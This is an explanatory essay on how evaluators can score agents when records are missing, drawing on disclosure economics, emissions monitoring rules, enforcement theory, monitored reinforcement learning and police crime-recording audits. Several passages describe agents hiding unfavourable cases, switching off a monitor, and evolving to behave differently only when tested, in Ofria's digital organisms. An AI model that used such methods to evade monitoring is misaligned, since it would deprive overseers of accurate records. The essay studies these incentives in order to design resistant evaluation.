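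The result holds only if buyers can verify what the seller tells them. Grossman notes that a seller can prove the weight of a diamond, but a doctor can't prove that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. The seller must also know the quality, buyers must know that the seller knows, and disclosure must be free. Finally, buyers must be able to tell when the seller is holding something back.

Milgrom also worked out what happens when the buyer has time for only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer can conclude only that the others are no better than the worst piece shown. A reviewer who reads three of an agent's ten logs, chosen by the agent, is in the same position.

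If quality is too expensive to verify, a seller can offer a warranty on an outcome buyers will see for themselves, such as whether a car breaks down. Grossman showed that risk-averse buyers should then take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of low quality.

### Where the reasoning breaks down

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that shareholders can't be sure the manager has a forecast, so they can't distinguish a manager who is withholding one from a manager who has none.

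A small calculation shows how much cover this gives. Suppose suppliers' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share *q* of suppliers never took the test but are typical otherwise, with an average of 0.5. Tested suppliers stay silent if their score is below some threshold *t*. The silent group then consists of a share *q* of all suppliers with an average of 0.5, and a share (1 − *q*)*t* with an average of *t*/2. A supplier exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so

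*t* = (*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2) / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*),

which gives *t* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*).

A few suppliers who truly have no test result can make it possible for many others to hide theirs. If 1% of suppliers have no result, the threshold is about 0.09, and another 9% hide their results. If 4% have none, another 16% hide theirs.

A buyer could stop suppliers from withholding low scores by committing in advance to treat silence as zero. Every tested supplier with a score above zero would then publish, and only untested suppliers would stay silent. But these are typical suppliers, with an average of 0.5, and the buyer would be scoring them at 0. The buyer would be tempted to credit silence with 0.5 instead, and every tested supplier below 0.5 would then stop publishing. The rule works only if the buyer keeps to it even when it is unfair to nearly every silent supplier.

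People may also not be suspicious enough of missing information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers assumed the withheld information was better than it was, unless they got repeated feedback.

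Players' willingness to withhold information closely followed what they expected the other player to do, and those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding wasn't a mistake. In the example with five suppliers, if buyers value silence at 40, the suppliers with scores of 10 and 30 are right to keep quiet, and buyers overvalue them by an average of 20 points. Feedback would show buyers their error, but an evaluator of unrecorded cases often never learns how those cases went. A rule fixed in advance doesn't depend on anyone being suspicious of missing records.

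### Power plants with gaps in their readings

American power plants covered by the federal Acid Rain Program measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys every hour and must hold an allowance for each ton they emit. When a monitor fails, the plant can't leave the hour blank. It has to fill in a value, and eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the online text of the federal rules, sets out how. The value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's *availability*, the percentage of operating time for which it has produced valid data. These were the tiers for sulphur dioxide in August 2026:

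| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 80% to under 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Under 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | The same |

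In the first two tiers, a plant with a longer gap must use the percentile or the average of the hours before and after the gap, whichever is higher. The rules for nitrogen oxides have the same tiers, but the plant compares each missing hour with earlier hours when it was running at a similar load. If a newly certified monitor has no earlier valid data, the plant must use the highest potential concentration, according to eCFR.

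Suppose a plant's readings were 200 parts per million just before and after a 30-hour gap. Over the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile of its readings was 300, the 95th was 350 and the highest was 500. The highest concentration it could produce is 2,000. For each missing hour, it must report 300 if its monitor's availability is 96%, 350 if it is 92%, 500 if it is 85% and 2,000 if it is 75%.

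Only the last of these is a true worst case. If the plant had switched off its scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide, and was emitting 900, it would gain from the gap in each of the first three tiers. It would gain most from short gaps at high availability, when it could report 200. A monitor due to run all year can miss 438 hours before availability drops below 95%. If the plant emitted 900 in all of those hours, in gaps of a day or less, and 200 the rest of the time, its true average would be 235 and its reported average 200.

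The escalating tiers also limit this, because each hour that a plant hides lowers its availability, which can raise the value it must report for every later gap, including real breakdowns. A plant with a good record gets a lenient estimate when something fails, but it can lose that leniency by creating gaps on purpose.

The rules also let a plant replace some of the missing evidence by showing that its pollution controls were working properly during the gap. In the third tier, it can then use its highest reading from when the controls were on. In the fourth, it can use a figure based on how the controls perform instead of the plant's full potential emissions. This reduces the penalty for a genuine monitor breakdown without helping a plant that turned its scrubber off.

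The rules give plants a financial reason to keep their monitors running. High monitor availability alone wouldn't show how much the rules have changed plants' behaviour, because a plant might maintain its monitors well for other reasons.

### Pupils who miss the test

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, which replaced the No Child Left Behind Act, combines leaving cases out with assuming the worst. The share of pupils who count as proficient is

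proficient pupils / the larger of (pupils tested) and (95% of pupils who should have been tested).

If a school has 100 pupils, 60 of whom would pass, its rate rises from 60% to 60/95, or 63.2%, when five pupils who would fail stay at home. If 15 such pupils stay at home, the rate is still 63.2%, because the law counts ten of them as if they had taken the test and failed. The pass rate among those tested would be 60/85, or 70.6%. A school can therefore raise its rate by keeping up to 5% of its pupils out of the test, but gains nothing more by exceeding that limit.

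The formula treats a school that keeps weak pupils away from the test the same as one whose parents refuse it. If the 15 absent pupils are typical of the school, nine of them would have passed, yet the rate drops from 60% to 51/95, or 53.7%. The same formula applies to groups such as pupils with disabilities, and in a group of 20 the 5% allowance covers only one child.

The Act also requires states to factor low participation into school ratings, but lets them decide how. The consequences range from a lower rating to a plan for improving test attendance. Even a state that requires only a plan must use the formula, so missing pupils still count against the school's proficiency rate.

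### Classifiers that give no reason to withhold

Assuming the worst is harder when the evaluator judges a person from many pieces of information. A college could reject every applicant who leaves a test score blank, and nobody would withhold one. But as Krishnaswamy and colleagues point out, the college would also reject applicants who took only the SAT or only the ACT because their school required that test.

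They therefore looked for accurate classifiers that meet a weaker condition: removing information from an application must never turn a rejection into an acceptance. They called such classifiers *truthful* and showed that a college loses nothing by considering only these, because if applicants withhold whatever hurts them, any other classifier makes the same decisions as some truthful one.

In their example, each test score is either high or low. The college would like to accept anyone with a high SAT score and anyone with a high ACT score who never took the SAT, but reject applicants with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. It can't do this, because the applicants it wants to reject would leave out their SAT scores. The most accurate policy is to accept only people with a high SAT score. This rejects applicants with a high ACT score who never took the SAT, because the college can't tell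 them apart from applicants who withheld a low SAT score.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues designed three methods:

- *MINCUT* lists the possible applications and divides them into accepted and rejected groups with as few expected errors as possible. It rules out any division that rejects an application but accepts a copy with something removed. It gives the best possible classifier if the college knows how common each kind of application is, but with many features most combinations never appear in the training data.
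- *Hill-climbing* combines several simple classifiers. Each looks at a certain set of features and rejects anyone who is missing one of them. An applicant gets in if any of the classifiers says yes, so reporting more can only add chances. The researchers proved that every truthful classifier can take this form. Training improves each simple classifier in turn on the applicants that all the others reject.
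- *Incentive-compatible logistic regression* multiplies each feature by a weight and accepts applicants whose total is high enough. No feature or weight can be negative, and a missing feature counts as zero. A blank therefore adds the least that any value could add, which is the worst-case rule applied to each feature separately.

They tested these methods on credit approval data from four countries. They deleted 20% of the values at random to represent blameless gaps, then simulated applicants who withheld anything that would hurt them. Half the applicants in each dataset deserved approval, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table compares the third method with an ordinary logistic regression that fills each gap with the average or most common value. Both used all the features, with numbers sorted into ranges:

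| Method | Applicants | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps with typical values | Report everything | 80.9% | 65.9% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Fill gaps with typical values | Withhold | 72.3% | 55.4% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| Incentive-compatible regression | Either | 80.5% | 65.3% | 77.3% | 66.7% |

Protecting against withholding lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points when everyone was honest. Without that protection, accuracy on the Polish and Taiwanese data was no better than guessing when applicants withheld values. An applicant whose value is worse than the typical one does better by leaving it out, just as an agent that gets a fixed reward for hidden cases gains by hiding its worst ones.

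The other two methods were less accurate with this many features. Hill-climbing, limited to four features chosen from the training data, was 63% to 79% accurate, and MINCUT was 50% to 55% accurate. When all the methods had only four features, again sorted into ranges, MINCUT came within about two points of the best of the three on every dataset.

Filling gaps with typical values is sometimes safe by luck. In the Australian and Polish data with four unsorted features, the filled-in values mostly counted against the applicant, so applicants usually had nothing to gain by withholding information. The accuracy of ordinary regression was then within 0.1 points of that of hill-climbing.

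The simulated applicants knew exactly how the classifier worked and always used that knowledge to their best advantage. Real applicants would probably make mistakes, so they may do less damage to an unprotected classifier at first. People who apply repeatedly, or who can pay for advice, would behave more like the simulated applicants.

### Rewards that an agent never sees

In reinforcement learning, the agent itself may lack information. The standard model, a Markov decision process, describes a world in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new situation. A *Monitored Markov decision process* adds a monitor, which can hide a reward from the agent but never falsify it.

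In this model, the agent's goal is to maximize its total reward, including rewards it doesn't see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops getting feedback, but its task has not changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. Unseen failures still count toward the total, so the agent has no incentive to go unrecorded.

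The agent still has to work out what the unseen rewards are. It can eventually learn the best policy if it can observe each reward in at least some circumstances, but many different tasks would look identical to it if some rewards were never observable. The paper proposes assuming that every reward the agent can never see has the lowest possible value, and looking for the best policy under that assumption.

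In one illustration, an agent can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see. The left path may lead to a snake or to treasure worth more than the gold. An agent that assumes the worst takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

#### Looking before assuming the worst

An agent that assumes every unseen reward is terrible won't explore, so it may never discover rewards that it could have observed. The algorithm in the paper solves this with two kinds of episode. In some, the agent ignores its task and earns an artificial bonus for trying to see rewards it has never seen. The bonus shrinks with each failed attempt. In the others, the agent follows the best policy it knows, assuming that any reward still unseen has the lowest possible value. The exploratory episodes become rarer as training goes on.

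One test of this approach used a small grid where treasure is worth 1 point, gold 0.1 and a snake −10. Some squares also take away 10 points, but the agent never sees this penalty. A button turns the monitor on or off, and the agent loses 0.2 points for every step with it on. The agent learned to reach the treasure while avoiding both the snake and the hidden penalties. It did so even when the monitor showed a reward only 5% of the time, though learning took much longer. An earlier algorithm kept crossing the squares with hidden penalties because it started with random guesses about those squares and never received evidence against them. Across 48 benchmark tests, the new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

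The trained agent also switched the monitor off if it was on, but this only avoided losing the 0.2 points per step. Unlike the cleaning robot that closes its eyes, the agent behaved just as well unobserved, because the hidden penalties still counted towards its goal.

The grid was a favourable test of pessimism because the unseen squares had the lowest possible reward. The agent would still have avoided them if their reward had been high.

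#### The worst of several plausible guesses

That algorithm counts how often the agent has been in each situation, so it suits only small worlds. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used neural networks in a larger world, where a robot waters eight plants in a room of 100 squares. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. One network learns to predict rewards from the rewards the robot has seen, and the robot uses these predictions everywhere.

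In one version, the monitor covered only the left half of the room, but the robot watered plants about equally well in both halves. An agent that strictly assumed the worst would have counted every step in the right half as a loss of 1 point, so it would have stayed out and left the plants there dry.

The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one loses a point but the robot never observes the loss. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, so the guess that had worked for familiar plants in an unfamiliar place did not work for an unfamiliar kind of plant.

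The remedy is a milder form of pessimism that uses 500 networks, each trained on the same observed rewards from a different random start. The monitored half now contained both ordinary plants and cacti, and the other half contained these and new kinds of plant. The networks' predictions were similar for plants like those in the monitored half and differed for new kinds. During training, the method repeatedly drew ten networks at random and improved the policy using the one, or the five, that predicted the worst results for it.

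A robot that relied on ordinary predictions watered one new kind of plant about four times per episode, though this varied greatly between runs. The most cautious policy watered it about a fifth as often. That policy also watered the ordinary plants 29% more than before in the monitored half and 16% more in the other half, so its caution about the new plants did not carry over to the ordinary ones.

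This method assumes the worst of several values that fit the evidence, rather than the worst conceivable value. It is much less wasteful, but it depends on the networks' predictions differing where evidence is lacking. If all 500 networks made the same error about a new plant, even the most pessimistic prediction would not reveal it.

### What the rule costs

Assuming the worst punishes people who have innocent reasons for missing records, and those people may belong to the same group. Krishnaswamy and colleagues mention immigrants who have no credit history in their new country. They think some of this harm is unavoidable, because if an applicant with no information could get in, everyone could get in by providing none. An evaluator can reduce the harm by accepting other evidence, as the power plant rules do with evidence that a plant's controls were working.

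An agent may also put effort into being monitored that would be better put into its task. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this in a version of the watering task where the robot could ask to be monitored, for a penalty of 0.2 points per step. When unseen rewards counted as zero, the robot asked constantly. When it learned only from the rewards it saw, it asked whenever it watered a plant. When a network predicted the unseen rewards, the robot learned to stop asking and came close to the best possible score.

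Rewards in that task can fall below zero. If an unseen step counted as −1, the robot would do better by using monitoring on every step, even when it was only walking across the floor, because a reward of 0 minus the 0.2 deduction for monitoring is better than −1. Over a 100-step episode, it would lose 20 points to monitoring. This waste resembles overjustification, in which an agent does worse work to look better to a suspicious evaluator.

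The rule also requires that there be a worst value and that the evaluator know it. A test answer can't be worse than wrong, and a plant's fuel limits how much sulphur dioxide it can emit. But a trading program's losses may have no obvious limit, and whatever loss the evaluator assumed for a missing record, the program would be better off hiding any larger one. If the assumed loss were very large, a single lost record could outweigh a year of good work.

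It can be unclear whether the worst value is a high one or a low one. When an oxygen reading is missing, the power plant rules usually call for a low value, because less oxygen in the chimney gas means the plant burned more fuel. For moisture, the harsher value can be either high or low, depending on which equation the plant uses to calculate its emissions. An evaluator who always filled in the largest number would sometimes reward missing data.

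## Checking a random sample

Assuming the worst about unrecorded cases penalizes agents whose records went missing by accident. An evaluator who is able to inspect some cases can instead pick them at random and find out how they went. The evaluator can then use the sample to estimate how the other cases went, provided they know how likely each case was to be picked.

### Inverse-probability weighting

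Suppose a factory makes 900 batches of a product by a routine process and 100 by a risky one. An inspector checks each routine batch with probability 1/30 and each risky batch with probability 1/2. She checks 30 routine batches, of which one is faulty, and 50 risky ones, of which ten are faulty. In total, 11 of the 80 batches she checks are faulty, or 14%, but she deliberately checks a much larger share of the risky batches. To correct for this, she counts each routine batch she checked as 30 batches and each risky one as two. This gives an estimate of 1 × 30 + 10 × 2 = 50 faulty batches, or 5% of the 1,000.

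This method, which also corrected policy B's score in the 100-job example, is called *inverse-probability weighting*. A case that had probability *p* of being recorded counts 1/*p* times. Let *y*<sub>i</sub> be the outcome of case *i*, *p*<sub>i</sub> its probability of being recorded, and *R*<sub>i</sub> a number that is 1 if the evaluator has a record of it and 0 if not. The estimated total is

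the sum over all cases of *R*<sub>i</sub> × *y*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>.

The average value of *R*<sub>i</sub> is *p*<sub>i</sub>, which cancels the *p*<sub>i</sub> in the denominator, so the expected value of the estimate is the sum of the *y*<sub>i</sub>, the true total. A single estimate can still be far from the true total. If the inspector had found two faulty routine batches instead of one, her estimate would have been 80.

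The evaluator has to know *p*. The company had to estimate it from logs that the agent had helped to shape, but the inspector sets it herself with a random number generator. *p* also has to be above zero for every case, because weighting the batches she opens can't correct for a group she never opens.

### Becker's multiplier

Economists arrived at the same formula by asking how large a fine should be. Suppose a firm saves money by dumping a barrel of waste, which does $100 of harm. If the regulator always caught it, a $100 fine would make the firm dump only when it saved more than the harm it caused. If the regulator catches it with probability *p*, the expected fine is *p* times the fine *f*. Setting *pf* equal to the harm *h* gives

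*f* = *h*/*p*.

If dumping a barrel does $100 of harm and has a 20% chance of being detected, the fine should be $500, which is the harm divided by the chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this rule to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit the economist Gary Becker with making it prominent. The expected fine is then $100 per dumped barrel, so the total fines are an inverse-probability estimate of the total harm.

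Becker (1968) argued in *Crime and Punishment* that catching offenders uses up police time, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. If the government can choose both the fine and the chance of conviction, he wrote, the best chance of conviction would be "arbitrarily close to zero". A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 fine gives the same expected fine as a one-in-five chance of a $500 fine, and it needs far fewer inspectors.

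Polinsky and Shavell list several reasons not to go that far. A firm can't pay more than it has, so if it is worth $2,000, the chance of detection must be at least 5% for the expected fine to reach $100. People also dislike risk, and rare, ruinous fines impose a lot of it.

### When the agent can lower the probability

In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the chance of detection depends only on how much the government spends. Becker had already noticed that offenders also spend money to lower it. He expected people with high earnings to pay more for careful planning, good lawyers and even bribes when the punishment is prison. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added such spending to the model and found that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best.

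In the barrel example, suppose a firm can pay $60 to dump at night, which lowers its chance of detection from 20% to 5%. The regulator doesn't know this and leaves the fine unchanged.

| Fine | Expected cost of dumping openly | Expected cost of dumping at night | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $60 | $75 | −$15 |
| $500 | $100 | $85 | $15 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $110 | $90 |
| $2,000 | $400 | $160 | $240 |

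If hiding costs *c* and lowers the probability from *p* to *q*, the firm gains (*p* − *q*)*f* − *c* by hiding, which grows with the fine *f*. Becker's rule sets the fine at $500, which is high enough that the firm hides. The regulator then collects an average of $25 per barrel while each barrel still does $100 of harm, so an estimate of the harm based on the fines would be too low by a factor of four.

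Larger fines still deter some dumping. A firm that saves $105 per barrel by dumping would do it at a fine of $500 but not at $1,000. However, the firms that keep dumping have six times as much to gain from hiding it.

In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) calls this the detection avoidance principle. He was writing after a run of American corporate scandals, including one in which the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had destroyed documents about its client Enron on the eve of an investigation. Congress broadened the definition of obstruction of justice, and the commission that sets sentencing guidelines roughly doubled the sentence for serious cases. Sanchirico argues that punishing concealment is a fairly weak remedy because it gives offenders a reason to conceal less but also a reason to hide whatever concealment they still do.

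At a fine of $500, dumping at night saves the firm $15. Suppose the regulator adds a $300 penalty for concealment, which it discovers 10% of the time. Dumping at night now has an expected cost of $85 + $30 = $115, more than the $100 for dumping openly. But if the firm could cut that 10% to 1% by spending another $10 on covering its tracks, its expected cost would be $85 + $10 + $3 = $98, and it would dump at night again. Doubling the concealment penalty would raise that cost to $101, making open dumping cheaper. So penalties for concealment can work, but each increase also gives the firm more reason to spend money covering its tracks.

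Sanchirico would rather change how investigators gather evidence, to exploit people's mental limits and the fragility of conspiracies. For example, interviewing witnesses separately makes it harder for them to tell the same false story. In the barrel example, if a change kept the night-time chance of detection at 10%, hiding would save $50 in fines but cost $60.

Tabbach, in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that the case against very large penalties holds only under certain conditions. He adds that avoidance itself burdens offenders, so it can sometimes replace a punishment that costs society more, such as prison. Langlais, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, extends Malik's model and shows that a tougher policy can lead to fewer arrests even though offenders commit more crimes. A government that judged its policy by arrests would then think the policy was working.

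### When the weight follows the true probability

Suppose instead that the regulator knows night dumping has a 5% chance of detection and sets the fine for it at $2,000. The expected fine is $100 again, so the firm gains nothing from the $60 it spent on hiding. Whatever probability of detection *q* the firm chooses, its expected fine is *q* × *h*/*q* = *h*, so it no longer has an incentive to go unrecorded.

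The price is that the estimate becomes very erratic. A dumped barrel counts as *h*/*p* with probability *p* and as nothing otherwise, so the variance of its contribution is

*h*²/*p* − *h*² = *h*²(1 − *p*)/*p*,

which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The following table shows what happens when a firm dumps 100 barrels, for a true harm of $10,000, and the regulator detects each one independently:

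| Chance of detection | Each detected barrel counts as | Standard deviation of estimated harm | Chance that the estimate is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $500 | $2,000 | Almost none |
| 5% | $2,000 | $4,359 | 0.6% |
| 1% | $10,000 | $9,950 | 37% |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $31,607 | 90% |

In every row the estimate averages $10,000. In the last row, though, it is nearly always zero and occasionally $100,000 or more.

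This matters most when the evaluator rewards only the best scorers. Suppose 20 firms each dump 100 barrels, and the regulator gives a contract to the one with the lowest estimated harm. Ten firms dump openly, so each barrel has a 20% chance of being detected, and the other ten have lowered that chance to 1%. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the secretive firms has an estimate of zero, so one of them almost certainly wins. Hiding makes an extremely good score much more likely without improving a firm's average score, so any selection process that keeps only the top scorers would favour it.

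Limited wealth also restores the incentive to hide. A firm worth $2,000 can't pay the $10,000 fine needed when the chance of detection is 1%. Even if the regulator takes everything the firm has, the expected fine is only $20, so the firm gains by hiding whenever hiding costs less than $80.

The regulator also needs to learn the true probability of detection, which it can't work out from its own records. Ten detected barrels could mean about 50 dumped barrels or about 200, depending on whether the chance of detection was 20% or 5%. To find out, the regulator would have to search separately for barrels that its ordinary inspections missed.

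### Programs that slowed down for the test

Weighting corrects for how often an evaluator looks, but not for behaviour that changes when the evaluator looks. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria ran into this problem in a story that Lehman and colleagues collected. He was breeding digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, to study how they cope with high mutation rates. An organism could run faster, and so copy itself faster, by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to prevent these improvements so that he could study resistance to harmful mutations separately.

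He set the system to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then, to his surprise, began to rise.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs. They passed the test because they didn't appear to replicate, and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

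He changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed speed-boosting tasks at random, only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs such a task with probability *a*. It passes one test with probability 1 − *a* and is then fast on a given later occasion with probability *a*. The chance of both is *a*(1 − *a*), which peaks at 25% when *a* is one half. Passing by chance also brought a large benefit, because the system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred.

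Ofria finally succeeded by measuring replication in the evolving population itself. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

With fixed inputs, the test could not detect fast copying, so *p* was zero and more tests of the same kind would have found nothing. Random inputs made detection possible, but Ofria tested each organism only once. An organism that performed the task half the time would have had less than a 0.1% chance of passing all ten of ten independent tests.

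A sample is evidence about the setting it came from. The air monitors that ran on a published one-in-six-day schedule gave accurate readings, but the air was slightly cleaner on those days than on the rest. An evaluator should therefore sample from real work where possible, preferably choosing cases after the agent has finished them, when it can no longer change its behaviour. A special test is a good substitute only if the agent can't distinguish it from real work. Even then, the evaluator needs many tests if the agent behaves randomly.

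### Random tax audits in Denmark

Tax authorities audit returns after they are filed, and usually choose ones that look suspicious. This helps them recover money, but the results would exaggerate how much people evade in general. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) instead studied a stratified and representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

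The researchers separated income according to who reported it. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, which can check the taxpayer's return against their figures. Other income, such as much of what self-employed people earn, is reported only by the taxpayer. The audits found that people had failed to declare 41.6% of this self-reported income, while evasion was close to zero for income that a third party had also reported. Most Danish income is reported by third parties, so evasion was modest overall.

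The 41.6% is an estimate of what auditors could find, and it is probably too low, because cash payments may leave nothing for an auditor to examine. An earlier version of the study, by Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), put the figure at 37%. The experiment also didn't assign people to types of income. Self-employed people may differ from employees in ways that affect how honestly they report, but only a very large difference would explain a gap of this size.

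The evidence about checking is stronger, because audits and letters were randomly assigned. People who had been audited declared more self-reported income the next year than people who had not. The letters also raised self-reported income, and in the 2010 version Kleven and colleagues found a larger increase when the letters stated a higher probability of an audit, as the theory of expected fines predicts. Neither audits nor letters affected income that third parties reported, where there was little evasion to correct.

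The experiment measured what people declared but not what they did to avoid detection. If a threatening letter led some taxpayers to declare more and others to ask for cash, the results would show only the extra declarations. The experiment therefore supports the idea that checks deter evasion, but it doesn't test Sanchirico's claim that penalties also encourage concealment.

### Crimes that the police did not record

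When someone reports a crime in England or Wales, the police log an incident and then decide whether to record it as a crime. Forces used to have targets for reducing crime, and according to the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, the targets gave officers an incentive to record fewer crimes.

The police inspectorate, HMIC, checked all 43 forces by searching samples of reported incidents for crimes that the force should have recorded but hadn't. HMIC's *Crime Recording: Making the Victim Count* (2014) estimated that 19% of reported crimes went unrecorded, more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 in rape cases.

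The inspectors looked for dishonest manipulation and found little hard evidence of it. Many officers alleged it in an online survey, but none came forward with proof. Some forces admitted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past. HMIC blamed most of the failures on poor supervision and officers who didn't know the rules. Both explanations can be true, since a force under pressure to show less crime has little reason to correct mistakes that make crime look lower.

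#### What happened after 2014

Later inspections, by what is now His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, found much higher recording rates. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, from August 2025, gives the latest figures, and the Office for Statistics Regulation gives the one for 2021–22:

| Inspections | All crime | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
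|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2021–22 | 92.4% | – | – |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

The margin of error for all crime was 2.0 points in 2014 and 0.3 points in 2021–22, so chance can't explain the rise between those years. The last row is harder to interpret because the official rules for counting crimes changed in 2023, and the Office for Statistics Regulation says that results since then are not comparable with earlier ones. HMICFRS still reports a gain of 14.3 points since 2014, though it acknowledges that rule changes contributed.

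A change in the rules can raise the rate even if officers do nothing differently. Under the current rules, if a victim reports harassment and another offence by the same person, the force should usually record only one crime. A force that records one crime in such a case scores 100%, but it would score 50% under a rule that required it to record both.

In 2014 the inspectors took enough cases from each force to make a reliable estimate for the country, but not for individual forces. From 2016 the samples were large enough for both. Inspectors sample violence, sexual offences and other crimes separately, then weight the results to get an overall rate.

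That rate can be used to estimate how many crimes are missing. Forces recorded 5,309,536 crimes in the year to March 2025, and HMICFRS estimates that 2.3% of these should not have been recorded. Removing them leaves about 5.19 million. Dividing by 0.948 gives 5.47 million, so about 285,000 crimes went unrecorded, which matches HMICFRS's own estimate. The same division can keep better recording from being mistaken for more crime. If a force's recording rate rises from 80% to 95% while the true number of crimes stays at 100,000, its recorded crime rises from 80,000 to 95,000, and a force judged on that count would appear to be doing worse.

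The over-recorded 2.3% show why a sample should be checked for errors in both directions. HMICFRS found that officers sometimes recorded a crime just in case, and an inspection that looked only for missing crimes would have encouraged this.

#### How much credit the inspections deserve

The Office for Statistics Regulation calls outside auditing a key driver of the improvement. All nine forces it interviewed said inspections had been instrumental, and several had overhauled their systems after one. Cleveland Police's figure rose from 83.4% in a 2018 inspection to 96.4% in 2021–22. But every force faced inspection, so there are no uninspected forces to compare them with. Over the same period, forces also moved away from targets, improved training and separated the staff who record crime from those who monitor performance. The inspections probably prompted some of these changes, but the figures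 can't show how much each change helped.

The main sample also misses some crimes, because inspectors choose only incidents whose opening code, the label police give an incident when it comes in, suggests a crime. A crime under a different label has no chance of selection, however large the sample. HMIC warned in 2014 that its estimate might be too low for this reason, and that some of the missing crimes could be among incidents labelled as antisocial behaviour. In 2021–25, inspectors looked separately at incidents that forces had closed as antisocial behaviour aimed at a particular person. Forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in these incidents, and half of the unrecorded crimes were harassment.

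For 2025–27, HMICFRS has made crime recording part of its broader inspections of how forces investigate crime and protect vulnerable people. It will consider a full audit only if it becomes concerned about a force. This costs less, but a force's chance of a full audit now depends partly on how good its recording appears. Recording can worsen after a good inspection. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of reported crimes in its 2016 inspection and 85.6% in 2021–22.

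## Records the agent cannot influence

Inspections of crime recording have to continue because police officers still decide which reports to record. An evaluator can avoid that problem by taking the record from a source the agent doesn't control, which makes premise 2 false. The evaluator can also leave the agent's influence over the record in place and design the score so that the agent gains nothing by using it. Governments have mostly tried the first approach, and AI theorists have mostly worked on the second.

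### Counting possible organ donors from death certificates

In the United States, non-profit organ procurement organizations (OPOs) identify people who could donate organs after death, and get the organs to transplant hospitals. Each has a territory to itself. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies them, used to require each OPO to pass two of three performance measures. One was

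donation rate = donors among eligible deaths / eligible deaths.

A death was eligible, roughly, if doctors had declared the patient brain dead and the patient was not too old and had no disease that ruled out donation. Organ procurement organizations (OPOs) reported the number of eligible deaths themselves. When it announced new measures, CMS (2020) pointed out that an OPO could leave out people who were less likely to provide a usable organ.

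Suppose an OPO has 100 eligible deaths and 70 donors, for a rate of 70%. If it leaves ten of the 30 people who didn't donate out of its count of eligible deaths, its rate rises to 70/90, or 78%, even though nobody receives an extra organ.

Another of the old measures was the average number of organs per donor, which discouraged OPOs from pursuing donors who could give few organs. If 70 donors provide 245 organs, the average is 3.5. Adding an older donor who can give only one kidney lowers it to 246/71, or 3.46. Critics quoted in CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2020) said that OPOs were overlooking such donors for this reason.

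There is less evidence that OPOs manipulated the count of eligible deaths than the incentive would suggest. CMS said they could do it, but its announcement gave no example of an OPO that had. *Organ retrieval and collection of health information for donation*, which describes a dataset from six OPOs, shows how much the choice of count can matter. Between 2015 and 2020, hospitals referred many more patients to these OPOs, while the number of suitable deaths on death certificates stayed flat. Donors fell slightly as a share of referrals but rose as a share of those deaths. The OPOs' own records made them look worse than the death certificates did, so the difference isn't a sign of cheating.

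The 2020 rule replaced all three measures with two new ones:

donation rate = donors / deaths consistent with donation

transplantation rate = organs transplanted / deaths consistent with donation

The denominator of the donation rate now comes from death certificates. It counts people aged 75 or under who died in hospital from a cause compatible with donation. If the certificates record 500 such deaths, the OPO with 70 donors has a donation rate of 14%. Leaving ten people out of its own files no longer changes that rate, but finding one more donor raises it to 14.2%.

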